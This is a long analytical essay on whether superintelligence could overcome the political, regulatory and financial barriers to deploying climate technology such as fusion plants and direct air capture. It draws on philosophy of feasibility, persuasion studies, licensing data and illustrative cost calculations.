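The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use "can" in different senses. Suppose a superintelligence designs a fusion plant that would sell electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. A region has to approve the plant in a referendum, and polls show that 70 percent of voters oppose it. Can the region have cheap fusion power?

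A cheap fusion plant can be built in the sense that physics allows it. If suppliers already know how to make the parts, it can also be built with present means. It would open if everyone cooperated, but given how people are likely to vote, it won't. Someone who says "we can have cheap fusion" and someone who answers "no, we can't" may therefore agree about every fact and be using "can" in different senses.

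The next table applies the four senses to real cases as they stand in late 2026. The entries are rough judgements.

| Sense of "can" | Clean water in a poor city | Cheap fusion power | Removing 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | Yes | No known law forbids it | Yes |
| Buildable with present means | Yes | No | Yes, but at a high price |
| Achievable if everyone cooperated | Yes, within years | Perhaps, after more development | Yes, over decades |
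| Likely, given how people will act | Often not | Disputed | Not while so few people will pay |

The water system fails only in the last row, so Fukuyama chose a problem that better engineering can do little more to solve. Cheap fusion is uncertain in earlier rows, where a superintelligence might help a great deal. His example is therefore good evidence that knowledge isn't always enough, but not that a superintelligence would achieve little in energy.

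Optimists tend to infer what will happen from what is possible. Altman's evidence is that AI systems keep getting more capable, which bears mainly on what people could design and build, but he concludes that the triumphs "will" become commonplace. Critics treat what is unlikely as impossible. Fukuyama's water example is about how people are likely to act, yet he concludes from it that a machine could not overcome their resistance. He gives good reasons to think that reform is difficult, but not that it is impossible.

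### Are the voters unable or unwilling?

Political philosophers have long argued about whether unwillingness is a kind of inability. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Ability in this sense requires more than possibility. It is possible to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, but nobody is able to do it, because most attempts fail.

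Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the dump. He has no illness or phobia that stops him. Estlund argues that Bill's selfishness doesn't excuse him, because he would succeed if he tried. If everyone else were equally selfish, they would all have the same poor excuse, so the requirement would still hold even if such selfishness were part of human nature.

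By Estlund's test, the voters in the imaginary region can approve the fusion plant, because ticking "yes" is no harder than ticking "no" and they would succeed if most of them tried. So the claim that the region "can't" have fusion power is false in Estlund's sense, and the voters could not use it as an excuse. But that doesn't mean they ought to approve the plant. Bill has no good reason for dumping his rubbish, while the voters might reasonably distrust the operator or prefer to build something else.

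David Wiens challenged Estlund's claim that people can do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Southwood thinks that Estlund's argument fails but that Estlund could resist his opponents in another way. The dispute matters little for the referendum, because the voters could bring themselves to vote differently but don't want to.

Estlund's argument also supports technological optimism less than it may seem to, because he is defending standards of justice. He says that a proposal for an institution is worthless if it ignores how people will behave, and in *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) he likewise says that he is not defending practical proposals. Someone who offers a fusion design as a way to stop global warming is making a practical proposal. If voters reject the fusion plant for bad reasons, Estlund's view allows us to blame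 them rather than the engineers, but the coal plant it was meant to replace will keep running.

### How feasible is it, and for whom?

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith count a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if people could actually bring it about. They propose a categorical test for whether an outcome is feasible at all and a comparative test for how feasible it is.

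*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) describes an account in which only hard constraints can make something completely infeasible. These include logical contradictions and the laws of nature, which rule out a reactor that creates energy from nothing. Soft constraints include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives. They make an outcome less likely, but people can in principle overcome all of them. Opposition to a reactor from 70 percent of voters is a soft constraint.

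On this account, almost none of the barriers to implementing fusion are strictly insurmountable. That conclusion seems to favour the optimists too easily. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith, who co-wrote the account, calls an outcome feasible in a yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action with any chance at all of producing it. She argues that a simple yes or no is nearly useless in politics, because people need to know how feasible each option is. The fusion plant is feasible in the yes-or-no sense, but its feasibility is very low because it will almost certainly lose a referendum.

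She also asks who could act. A fruit-pickers' union can pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they spoil, because it has a way of making decisions and coordinating its members. A crowd who happen to live nearby can't do so in her sense, even if there are enough of them to pick the grapes. By this standard, an electorate in a referendum probably counts as an agent, since the vote is a procedure for deciding, but the world's population doesn't. So "humanity" is not an agent that could decide to remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Governments and companies would first have to agree on who does what.

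The same barrier can also be a constraint for one agent but not for another. Silva's list of soft constraints includes other people's motives but not one's own. Voters' opposition is an obstacle for the company that wants to build the plant, but for the voters it is a choice. The company can truthfully say that it can't build there, but it would be odd for the voters to say that they can't allow it.

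Feasibility also changes over time. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can take a class and learn it. Likewise, a developer could run a plant safely somewhere else for five years and then ask the region again. The referendum result is evidence of what was feasible in the year it was held. But an outcome may become feasible too late. If it takes thirty years to win the voters over, the barrier is effectively permanent for anyone who needs to cut emissions by 2045.

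Wiens objects that soft constraints have hard limits, because people have only so much money, labour and political energy, and using these for one goal leaves less for others. Silva replies that people can judge one goal at a time. He can find out whether he can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without knowing whether he could also cook every other dish he likes. Wiens's point matters more for energy, because a country might have enough electricians and construction crews to build fusion plants, expand its grid or install capture machines, but not to do all three in the same decade. Silva accepts that people have to consider such combinations when they decide what to do.

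### Professor Procrastinate and the fusion plant

Even if everyone agrees that the voters could approve the plant but probably won't, a government still has to decide whether to pay for it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a similar decision in a 1986 paper, which Estlund summarizes. In their example, Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept a journal's request for a book review and to write it. He is able to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish. Should he accept?

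Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting and then writing the review is the best thing he could do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he ought not to accept, because if he does, the journal will get no review. They still hold that he ought to accept and write it. These claims are consistent because a duty to do two things together doesn't always imply a duty to do each one. Similarly, it may be good to have steak with steak sauce, but that doesn't make it good to have the sauce alone.

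The fusion plant has a similar structure. Suppose it costs $6 billion, must be finished before the referendum, and would bring $15 billion in benefits if it ran. Building and approving it would leave the region $9 billion better off, so a possibilist could recommend it. An actualist would ask how the vote will go. With a 10 percent chance of approval, the expected benefit is $1.5 billion, so building the plant loses $4.5 billion on average. The project would need a 40 percent chance of approval to break even. These numbers are invented, but Austria did build its reactor before its referendum, and voting first would have avoided most of the loss.

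Actualism seems clearly better for planning an energy system. Procrastinate, though, is predicting his own behaviour, which he controls, so his prediction sounds like an excuse. A government that expects voters to reject a plant is predicting what other people will do, and even many possibilists would let it take that into account. But a government that refuses to fund fusion because it expects its own ministers to delay the licence is much more like Procrastinate. It should license the plant promptly instead of treating its own delay as something outside its control.

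An actualist can also accept that a predicted refusal may change. If the government can change the vote by offering cheaper electricity or moving the plant, the outcome depends on which it chooses. The actualist has to compare the likely results of each option, including those that change people's minds.

### Changing the technology instead of the people

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used this kind of realism to argue for technology. His 1966 essay "Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?" popularized the term "technological fix", meaning a technology that reduces a social problem without first changing people's motives or institutions. Weinberg argued that social problems are usually harder than technical ones because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently. Engineers can make safer cars if drivers won't become more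 careful, and produce more fresh water if people won't use less.

Alvin Weinberg expected that within ten to twenty years, large nuclear plants would produce electricity and desalinate seawater along many dry coasts. Desalination now supplies much of the drinking water in Israel and the Gulf states without requiring people to change their habits, but nearly all of it runs on fossil fuels or ordinary grid electricity rather than dedicated reactors.

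Weinberg did not think technology could replace politics. He admitted that technological fixes often leave the causes of a problem in place and can create new problems. In his view, these fixes give politicians more options and more time. Fusion fits his idea quite well because it does not require persuading millions of consumers, though its developers would still have to persuade regulators, lenders and neighbours.

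Making a fix cheap doesn't always end the argument over it either. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist, described an American example in Project Syndicate in January 2023. After a federal agency raised concerns about air pollution from gas cookers, many people on the political right defended gas in the name of opposing government overreach. Wagner wrote that they could no longer object that the alternative cost more, because IKEA sold an induction plate for $70. A single plate doesn't replace a whole cooker, and nobody stopped households from buying one. Still, the episode suggests a limit to Amodei's prediction that cheaper climate technology would make many objections moot, since lower prices would remove objections about cost but not some people's objections to being told what to do.

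### When does a technological fix work?

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say when such fixes succeed in "Three rules for technological fixes", a 2008 commentary in *Nature*. Their rules are, in paraphrase:

1. The technology itself should contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People should be able to judge its effects by clear and largely uncontroversial measures.
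3. Research should improve a standardized technical core that already exists.

"Three Rules for Technological Fixes", a 2008 paper by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, contrasts vaccines with the teaching of reading. A vaccine produces immunity in much the same way wherever a nurse gives it. Doctors can count the cases it prevents, and researchers can build on vaccines that already work. A reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school, and experts disagree about how to measure success. Decades of research have therefore improved vaccination more than they have improved the teaching of reading.

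Sarewitz and Nelson thought that direct air capture met their rules. It acts directly on carbon dioxide in the air, without anyone having to reorganize the energy system. People can measure success by the tonnes removed. Although few researchers were working on it in 2008, the basic technology seemed feasible.

Their verdict still looks reasonable as a judgement about where research can make progress, but it leaves out much of what determines deployment, because a machine can meet all three rules and still have no customers. Vaccines benefit the person who receives them, and governments had been paying for them for generations, but air capture has neither advantage.

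Fusion does worse by these rules. A fusion plant doesn't remove carbon dioxide, and it prevents emissions only if it replaces fossil fuels. A growing economy might instead use its electricity in addition to the existing supply. Its output is easy to measure, but there is no standardized core to improve, since nobody has yet run a fusion power station. A superintelligence could supply that core by producing a working design that many manufacturers could copy, but somebody would still have to shut down the coal plants.

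### Which barriers are insurmountable?

The objection is right about any design that faces a fixed barrier. If a region will never accept a large fusion plant, the plant isn't a solution there, and improving its magnets is wasted effort. Optimists who answer such objections with more engineering don't address the barrier.

Critics often show that a barrier is high and then write as if it were insurmountable. A lost vote or a failed reform shows that one group refused one proposal under certain conditions. To prove that the barrier is insurmountable, critics would have to show that no change in price, location, ownership or law would have altered the result in the time available. Nobody has shown this for fusion in general, and it would be hard to show even for a single city's water supply.

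They would also have to show that every possible design runs into the same barrier. Suppose, for illustration, that each design has a 90 percent chance of facing a barrier that nobody can overcome. If those chances are independent across 20 designs, the probability that all of them fail is about 12 percent. If all 20 would fail for the same reason, it is still 90 percent. The number of designs a superintelligence could produce therefore matters much less than whether they share a barrier. Opposition to a reactor near a particular town may not apply to a smaller machine or one in the desert, but every kind of carbon removal that produces nothing to sell needs someone to pay for it.

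Austria shows both the strength and the limits of the objection. Parliament banned nuclear power stations within weeks of voters rejecting the Zwentendorf reactor in a referendum. Austria still needed electricity, so in the 1980s power companies built a coal-fired station a few kilometres away, at Dürnrohr.

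## Could superintelligence remove the barriers to deployment?

Austria's coal-fired station was a way around the country's ban on nuclear power. Eric Drexler expects AI to often find better ways around obstacles. In *The Bypass Principle*, he argues that forecasters overrate obstacles because they are concrete and obvious, while the ways around them are not.

Drexler has a point that barriers can sometimes be bypassed. Africa's mobile networks, for example, made up for the shortage of landlines. But nobody can evaluate a workaround until someone describes it, and large engineering projects have unexpected setbacks at least as often as unexpected good luck. It is more useful to consider whether Drexler's workarounds would work for particular plants.

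### Five ways round an obstacle

Drexler argues that AI can be useful without replacing engineers if it takes over most of their tasks. He says that a production system that is 90 percent automated could multiply what people achieve by about ten, so he thinks critics who dwell on the remaining 10 percent miss the point. He is right about output per worker, but his argument doesn't hold for the length of a project if the remaining 10 percent includes waiting for a licence.

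At the next level, AI replaces a whole process. Users and developers now decide what a product should do in a series of meetings, but AI systems could hold many of those conversations at once and check the answers against each other. At the level above that, new firms built around AI replace slow organisations. Drexler thinks this works best in supply chains, where customers care about the parts they receive, not how the supplier runs its offices.

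Drexler's other two levels concern regulation. AI can design a product to meet the rules from the start, which avoids later fixes. It could also search every country's laws for a place that allows the work, though Drexler limits this to tasks with "weak geographical constraints". He doesn't apply the scheme to fusion or air capture, so the entries below are illustrative.

| Level | Fusion plant | Direct air capture plant | What remains |
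|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting tasks | AI writes control software and checks weld scans | AI schedules the filters and spots failing fans | Crews pour concrete and drill wells |
| Replacing processes | Designer, utility and grid operator settle requirements in parallel | Capture, pipeline and storage firms plan one project | Each of them still has to sign |
| Replacing organisations | A new firm makes the magnets | A new firm makes the collectors | The region has one regulator and one grid operator |
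| Designing for compliance | The plant keeps very little tritium on site | The wells include the monitoring that regulators require | Hearings, lawsuits and votes |
| Choosing jurisdictions | The developer builds where licences are quick | The operator builds where rock and power are good | Power must reach its users, and removal needs a payer |

The grid is a particularly hard barrier to remove because developers can't switch grids the way they can switch magnet suppliers. American power projects that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. AI could speed up the engineering studies that cause part of this delay, but it could do less about delays from routing a new line across several hundred owners' land. A fusion company could avoid the grid by selling to a smelter or data centre next door. Those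 sales might pay for the first few plants, but they wouldn't replace the coal power that supplies a city.

Choosing a jurisdiction works much better for air capture than for fusion. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne removed in Iceland counts as much as a tonne removed in Texas, and an operator facing local opposition can move to an empty desert with suitable rock. The operator still has to find someone to pay for the removal. People will buy electricity from fusion, but they mostly want it where they live.

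In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover particle accelerators, instead of its much stricter rules for fission reactors. The fact that a fusion plant can't have a runaway chain reaction helped justify the lighter rules, but the commissioners still had to vote for them.

### Designs that need less agreement

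Amodei uses malaria to show how a technology's design can make it easier to deploy. People can catch malaria repeatedly and need treatment each time, so health workers have to keep reaching the same patients. A vaccine that worked after one dose would make the logistics much simpler. The existing malaria vaccines take four doses. If each child has an 80 percent chance of attending each appointment, regardless of whether they attended the others, only 41 percent get all four doses. With a one-dose vaccine, 80 percent would be fully vaccinated without parents or clinics changing anything they do.

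Somebody would still have to buy the vaccine. The Center for Global Development reports that the shortage of existing malaria vaccines has eased but that funding remains an obstacle, even with subsidies from Gavi, the alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines.

A superintelligence could ease some barriers to deployment by designing energy equipment to fit sites and grid connections that people have already approved. Britain plans to build its prototype fusion plant, STEP, on the site of a former coal station at West Burton in Nottinghamshire. Such a site has power lines, cooling water and neighbours who are used to a power station. For fission, a 2022 US government study estimated that reusing a coal station's infrastructure could save 15 to 35 percent of a new reactor's construction cost. A superintelligence could design fusion plants around the cooling supply and grid capacity of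 particular old stations, though this would perhaps make the plants less efficient.

There are plenty of these sites. The world has roughly 2,100 gigawatts of coal power. Fusion plants with the same total capacity, running 90 percent of the time, would generate about 16,600 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of the world's electricity.

Grid companies can also reduce the number of people who have to agree by hanging new wires on old pylons. Wires with a composite core sag less when they get hot, so they can carry up to about twice the current without a new route that people might oppose. A chemist could do the same for carbon capture by finding a filter material that fits the cartridges operators already use, or a liquid that a gas-processing plant could swap into its existing tanks.

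### Robots that build robots

Some barriers are shortages of labour or equipment, such as welders or magnet factories, which robots might end. "The Industrial Explosion", a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three stages of industrial growth. First, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year. Finally, tiny machines copy themselves within days or weeks. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resources that might limit it.

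The most detailed calculation is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), which uses government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. It assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and can therefore run robots, but that no other technology improves. It then estimates how fast the economy could grow if machines made all its inputs, including the robots that replace human workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

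| What doubles, and under which assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Automated industry, with most output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, including construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| The same industry reinvesting half its output | 20 months |
| The same industry without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then 2 |
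| Robot production at present | About 3 years |

The last row is from Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, which is more cautious about early growth. Output can't rise much above its present trend until new factories open. Makers of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, can currently supply enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times what companies now produce. Epoch AI expects this supply to increase, so it limits growth more in the first years than in later ones.

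A growing robot economy would compete with carbon removal for electricity. By Binder's figures, the first doubling of the electricity supply would more than cover the power needed to remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, if the rest of the world grew as fast as the United States and none of the extra electricity were used for anything else. Binder thinks coal and gas could power the robot economy's growth for a long time, and that giving them up would slow it. A country that wanted to grow quickly might therefore burn more fossil fuel before it removed any carbon.

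The tables also record what firms buy, so they leave out permission from objectors, which firms can't buy in the way they buy steel. A country that doubled its industry in a year would have to find room in that year for as many new factories, power stations and power lines as it already had. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the robots but thinks it won't stop them, because the build-out would move to the next state or country and "Someone would say yes." That is plausible for factories that make their owners rich, but much less so for carbon removal, because a country that says yes has to pay for it.

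### AI in permitting and licensing

People have already tested AI on one barrier, permitting. American regulators now have at most 18 months to license a commercial reactor design (*ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing*, Nuclear News, 2025). *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) compares a similar target with NuScale's small fission reactor, which took seven years and $500 million to license. Its analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications found that exchanges of information, such as the regulator's questions and audits, dominate the process.

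AI can write licensing documents. In early 2026 the US Department of Energy reported that a tool from the company Everstar had turned a safety analysis into 208 pages of a licence application in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the result called it consistent with "a Revision 0 document", or first draft, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). That saving matters little in a process that lasts years. An AI would help more if it could predict the regulator's questions and answer them in advance.

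Results for environmental reviews are more modest. OpenAI (2026) and a government laboratory tested AI agents on 102 drafting tasks taken from published environmental impact statements. Nineteen experts judged that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, up to about 15 percent of the drafting time. The tests used GPT-5, and newer models are better, so the saving is probably larger now. But faster drafting doesn't shorten the other stages of a review, just as instant design didn't shorten the other stages in the earlier project schedule.

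OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks. Its test can't support that forecast, because no official in it had to approve anything, and the company says the tasks leave out the "ambiguity and discretion" of real permitting decisions. Objectors will also have the same tools. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) mentions plans to help both the public and companies prepare and submit documents. A resident who could once manage a two-page letter may soon send 200 pages with references, and the agency will have to answer them.

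A licence does not guarantee that a plant will be built, as NuScale's later history shows. The regulator certified its design in January 2023. That November, the group of western American towns and utilities planning the first plant cancelled it because its expected price had risen and too few members would commit to buying the power.

### Can AI change how people vote?

A superintelligence would also have outstanding social skills, so perhaps it could change people's minds. The best evidence so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters with cash bonuses and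 weeks to prepare.

The AI was more persuasive than every group. In the first experiment, it moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI's methods narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI lost its advantage over them only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, which suggests that its advantage comes from supplying more information. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

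In the previous section's hypothetical region, 70 percent of voters oppose a fusion plant. If every opponent had such a conversation and 48 percent changed sides, support would rise from 30 to about 64 percent. If only half of them agreed to talk, support would reach about 47 percent and voters would still reject the plant. Both figures overstate the AI's effect, since changing an answer on a questionnaire isn't the same as changing a vote, and some people change their answers whoever they talk to.

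The effect also fades. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In another experiment, AI raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This is a problem for anyone using AI persuasion to get a power plant built, because public support has to last through years of construction and several elections. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that.

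An earlier study by Lin and colleagues came closer to a real collective decision by having a chatbot discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics when the chatbot argued for the measure, and fell considerably among proponents when it argued against, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the effect might not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). In a real campaign both sides would use AI, and much of the effect might cancel out. Massachusetts voters rejected the measure in November 2024 by about 57 percent to 43.

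### Which barriers should stay?

Even if AI could win any referendum, the result might not count as consent. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims an AI made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A developer could therefore win a vote by presenting people with many claims, some of them false. Honest persuasion is also possible, since some models in the study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

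Amodei doesn't think it is ethical to coerce people who refuse a beneficial technology. He would try to improve their understanding of the science, perhaps with AI's help. But individuals can't opt out of a fusion plant built near them. Someone who votes against the plant and loses still has to live near it, so she can consent only in the sense of having a fair say in a procedure she accepts.

Reducing friction can also conflict with consent. Amodei mentions that scientists could fight some diseases by releasing genetically altered mosquitoes, which would take a few central actions instead of millions of separate treatments. This is one of the lowest-friction approaches and also one of the hardest for people to opt out of.

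An aligned superintelligence could still shorten many delays without taking decisions away from anyone. It could answer a regulator's question overnight or show that a simpler test is just as safe. Other delays exist for people's benefit. Even if a machine could read every objection to a plant in seconds, residents would still need weeks to hear about the plan, discuss it and decide whether they object. Drexler, though interested in getting round obstacles, grants in *The Bypass Principle* that they "have also blocked folly".

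### Paying the people who lose

Some opponents are right that they would lose from deployment. Drexler (2018) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that much larger gains make it easier to leave everyone better off. He calls the range of outcomes in which all parties gain greatly "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. He assumes that the value of wealth grows like its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same to its owner.

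Suppose two parties each own half of everything. As total wealth grows, a party can accept half of the new total or try to grab 90 percent. If the grab fails, it keeps only its original wealth. The table measures a party's gain as the base-10 logarithm of its new wealth divided by its old wealth. The last column gives the risk of failure above which grabbing has a lower expected gain than accepting half. The growth factors of 1.5 and 1,000 are Drexler's, and the rest is illustrative.

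| Total wealth multiplies by | Gain from half | Gain from 90 percent | Grabbing is a bad bet above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.26 | 8% |

With thousandfold growth, even the party left with 10 percent would be 200 times richer than before, while with 50 percent growth it would be much poorer. The argument follows from its assumptions, but a footnote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* limits it to a single large move, not a series of small steps. Energy systems change one plant at a time. If people reach thousandfold growth through ten doublings and bargain over each one separately, they face the 46 percent in the middle row every time. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists as an open question which concrete actions would lead towards such a world.

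The surplus from a single plant can be enough to compensate its neighbors, even without thousandfold growth. The previous section's imaginary plant cost $6 billion and brought $15 billion in benefits, a surplus of $9 billion. Suppose 20,000 households nearby would each accept the plant for $100,000. Paying them all would cost $2 billion and leave $7 billion for everyone else.

But the households have to believe they will get the money. If they see only a 50 percent chance of payment, the developer has to promise each of them $200,000, or $4 billion in all. At 20 percent, the promise rises to $10 billion, more than the whole surplus. The deal is possible only if they think the chance of payment is above 22 percent. If a superintelligence halved the cost of the plant, the surplus would grow to $12 billion and the minimum chance would fall to 17 percent. Larger gains help, as Drexler argues,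 but trust matters more here, and a larger promise may be harder to believe.

People who live near nuclear plants have reason to be wary of promises. Under contracts with utilities, the US government was due to start collecting spent fuel from power stations in 1998. It never did, and the fuel is still there, even though courts have made the government pay the utilities billions of dollars in damages. A developer can avoid some of this distrust by putting the money it promises neighbours in a trust before they vote on the plant, or by giving them shares in the plant.

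Even if carbon removal prevented far more damage than it cost, no international authority could make the countries that benefit compensate those that pay for it. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was on course to miss its emissions target by a wide margin, and faced no penalty.

Some people also refuse compensation on principle. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a nuclear waste site. About 51 percent said they would accept the repository. When the researchers added an offer of several thousand francs a year for each resident, support fell to about 25 percent, and raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind. The village couldn't decide alone, and voters in the surrounding canton rejected the project in 1995 and 2002.

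## Should decisions today count on a future technical solution?

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would find a cheap way to stop global warming, or whether places like Wolfenschiessen would accept it. Governments still have to decide this year how many power lines and wind farms to pay for, and some people think the prospect of superintelligence should affect those decisions.

At an energy summit in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known argument for counting on a future technical solution. He expected AI's demand for electricity to far exceed what conservation could save. When presenters asked whether the world could meet that demand without abandoning its environmental goals, he said "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway". He would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", Business Insider reported.

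Schmidt's remark supports two different policies. He said that governments shouldn't hold AI back to save energy. His critics worry that the remark also supports going slowly on cutting emissions because AI will deal with the problem later. Schmidt didn't say this, and this broader policy would do far more harm if he were wrong.

Schmidt has since said little about AI solving the climate problem. In April 2025 he asked Congress for energy "in all forms", renewable or not, and said his industry believed superintelligence could arrive within a decade, according to Iyer's *Transcript* (2025). Three months later Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that "we certainly don't know what superintelligence will bring". In *Big tech should power its own AI ambitions*, Schmidt (2026) urged companies to build data centres next to their own power sources, but his reason was household electricity bills and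 he didn't mention the climate. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointed out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong.

### Are the climate goals lost anyway?

Schmidt is almost certainly right about the most ambitious goal, keeping warming below 1.5 degrees Celsius. According to *Global carbon budget*, a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, people will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. For an even chance of meeting the goal, they can emit only 150 billion tonnes more, less than four years' worth at that rate. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the annual count of emissions, called the goal "no longer plausible" in 2025, New Atlas reported.

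But further emissions still do harm even if the world misses the 1.5 degree goal. The remaining carbon budget is 510 billion tonnes for 1.7 degrees and 1,035 billion for 2 degrees, or 12 and 24 years of emissions at the present rate. People are also somewhat better organized than Schmidt suggested. Total emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the last decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before, and 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while growing. This progress is much too slow to meet the climate goals, but a government could lose it by waiting for a technical solution.

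### The odds of the broad bet

The broad bet succeeds only if superintelligence arrives in time, it finds a cheap solution, and people deploy it in time. The next table multiplies the chances of these three steps for three imaginary forecasters. The numbers are invented, and each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column shows how large the gain from success must be, compared with what people lose by making the bet, for the bet to break even.

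| Forecaster | Arrives in time | Finds a cheap solution | Deployed in time | All three | Gain needed per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 80% | 80% | 60% | 38% | $2.60 |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% | $13 |
| Doubtful | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0.6% | $167 |

Even the hopeful forecaster, who thinks each step is more likely than not, expects the bet to fail. A gamble with a 7.5 percent chance of success is still a good one if the prize is large enough and the stake small enough. The third chance is probably the hardest to raise. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, notes that new energy technologies often take decades to develop, so a superintelligence that arrived in 2035 would have to shorten that process a great deal to matter by 2045.

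### What would twenty years of waiting cost?

If carbon dioxide emissions stay at 43.3 billion tonnes a year, they will total 866 billion tonnes over twenty years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Twenty years of emissions would therefore add about 0.39°C of warming (probably between 0.23°C and 0.55°C) and use up more than four fifths of the carbon budget for 2°C.

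Some of these emissions would occur even if governments acted at once, since nobody can close every coal plant tomorrow. If a determined programme cut emissions to zero in a straight line over twenty years, the world would still emit 433 billion tonnes in that time. If governments started the same programme twenty years late, the world would emit 866 billion tonnes before it began and another 433 billion during it, so the delay would add 866 billion tonnes. If a superintelligence instead ended emissions overnight in year twenty, waiting for it would add 433 billion tonnes compared with starting the programme now.

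Removing 866 billion tonnes at $100 a tonne would cost about $87 trillion, roughly three quarters of what the world now produces in a year. At $350 a tonne, close to the central projections for mature air capture plants, it would cost about $300 trillion. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year would take 87 years.

A government could compare this cost with what it might save by waiting. Friedman, whose criticism of the bet comes below, puts the investment needed at more than $6 trillion a year, or $120 trillion over twenty years. Suppose governments wait and AI succeeds. It then ends emissions for free, and removing the extra carbon dioxide costs $10 a tonne. If AI fails, governments still pay the $120 trillion, twenty years late, plus the ordinary price for removal. The table shows how likely success must be for waiting to be cheaper.

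| Price of removal if AI fails | Break-even chance, all years counted equally | Break-even chance, later costs discounted by 3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per tonne | 44% | 9% |
| $350 per tonne | 73% | 60% |

The hopeful forecaster's 38 percent is enough in only one of the four cases, and the middling forecaster's 7.5 percent is enough in none. Discounting makes a big difference at the lower price because unspent money can earn a return for twenty years. A superintelligence might also make the world so much richer that $87 trillion would seem affordable, but in most cases where the bet fails, the world doesn't gain that wealth either.

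The calculation also makes waiting look better than it is. Much of the $6 trillion would replace money that people would have to spend on energy anyway, and the table leaves out all the damage that the extra heat does before anyone removes the carbon dioxide. Some of that damage is permanent. John Sterman, a professor of management at MIT, points out in MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) that inventing a way to cut emissions later won't refreeze Greenland and Antarctica.

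### AI's own emissions and savings

The narrow bet has a much smaller stake. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects in its central case that data centres will roughly double their electricity use, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3 percent of world demand. The agency's earlier base case had them using around 1,200 by 2035, with wide uncertainty after 2030 (IEA). Agency analysts writing in RiEnergia estimate the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to as much as 500 million in 2035 if people adopt AI rapidly.

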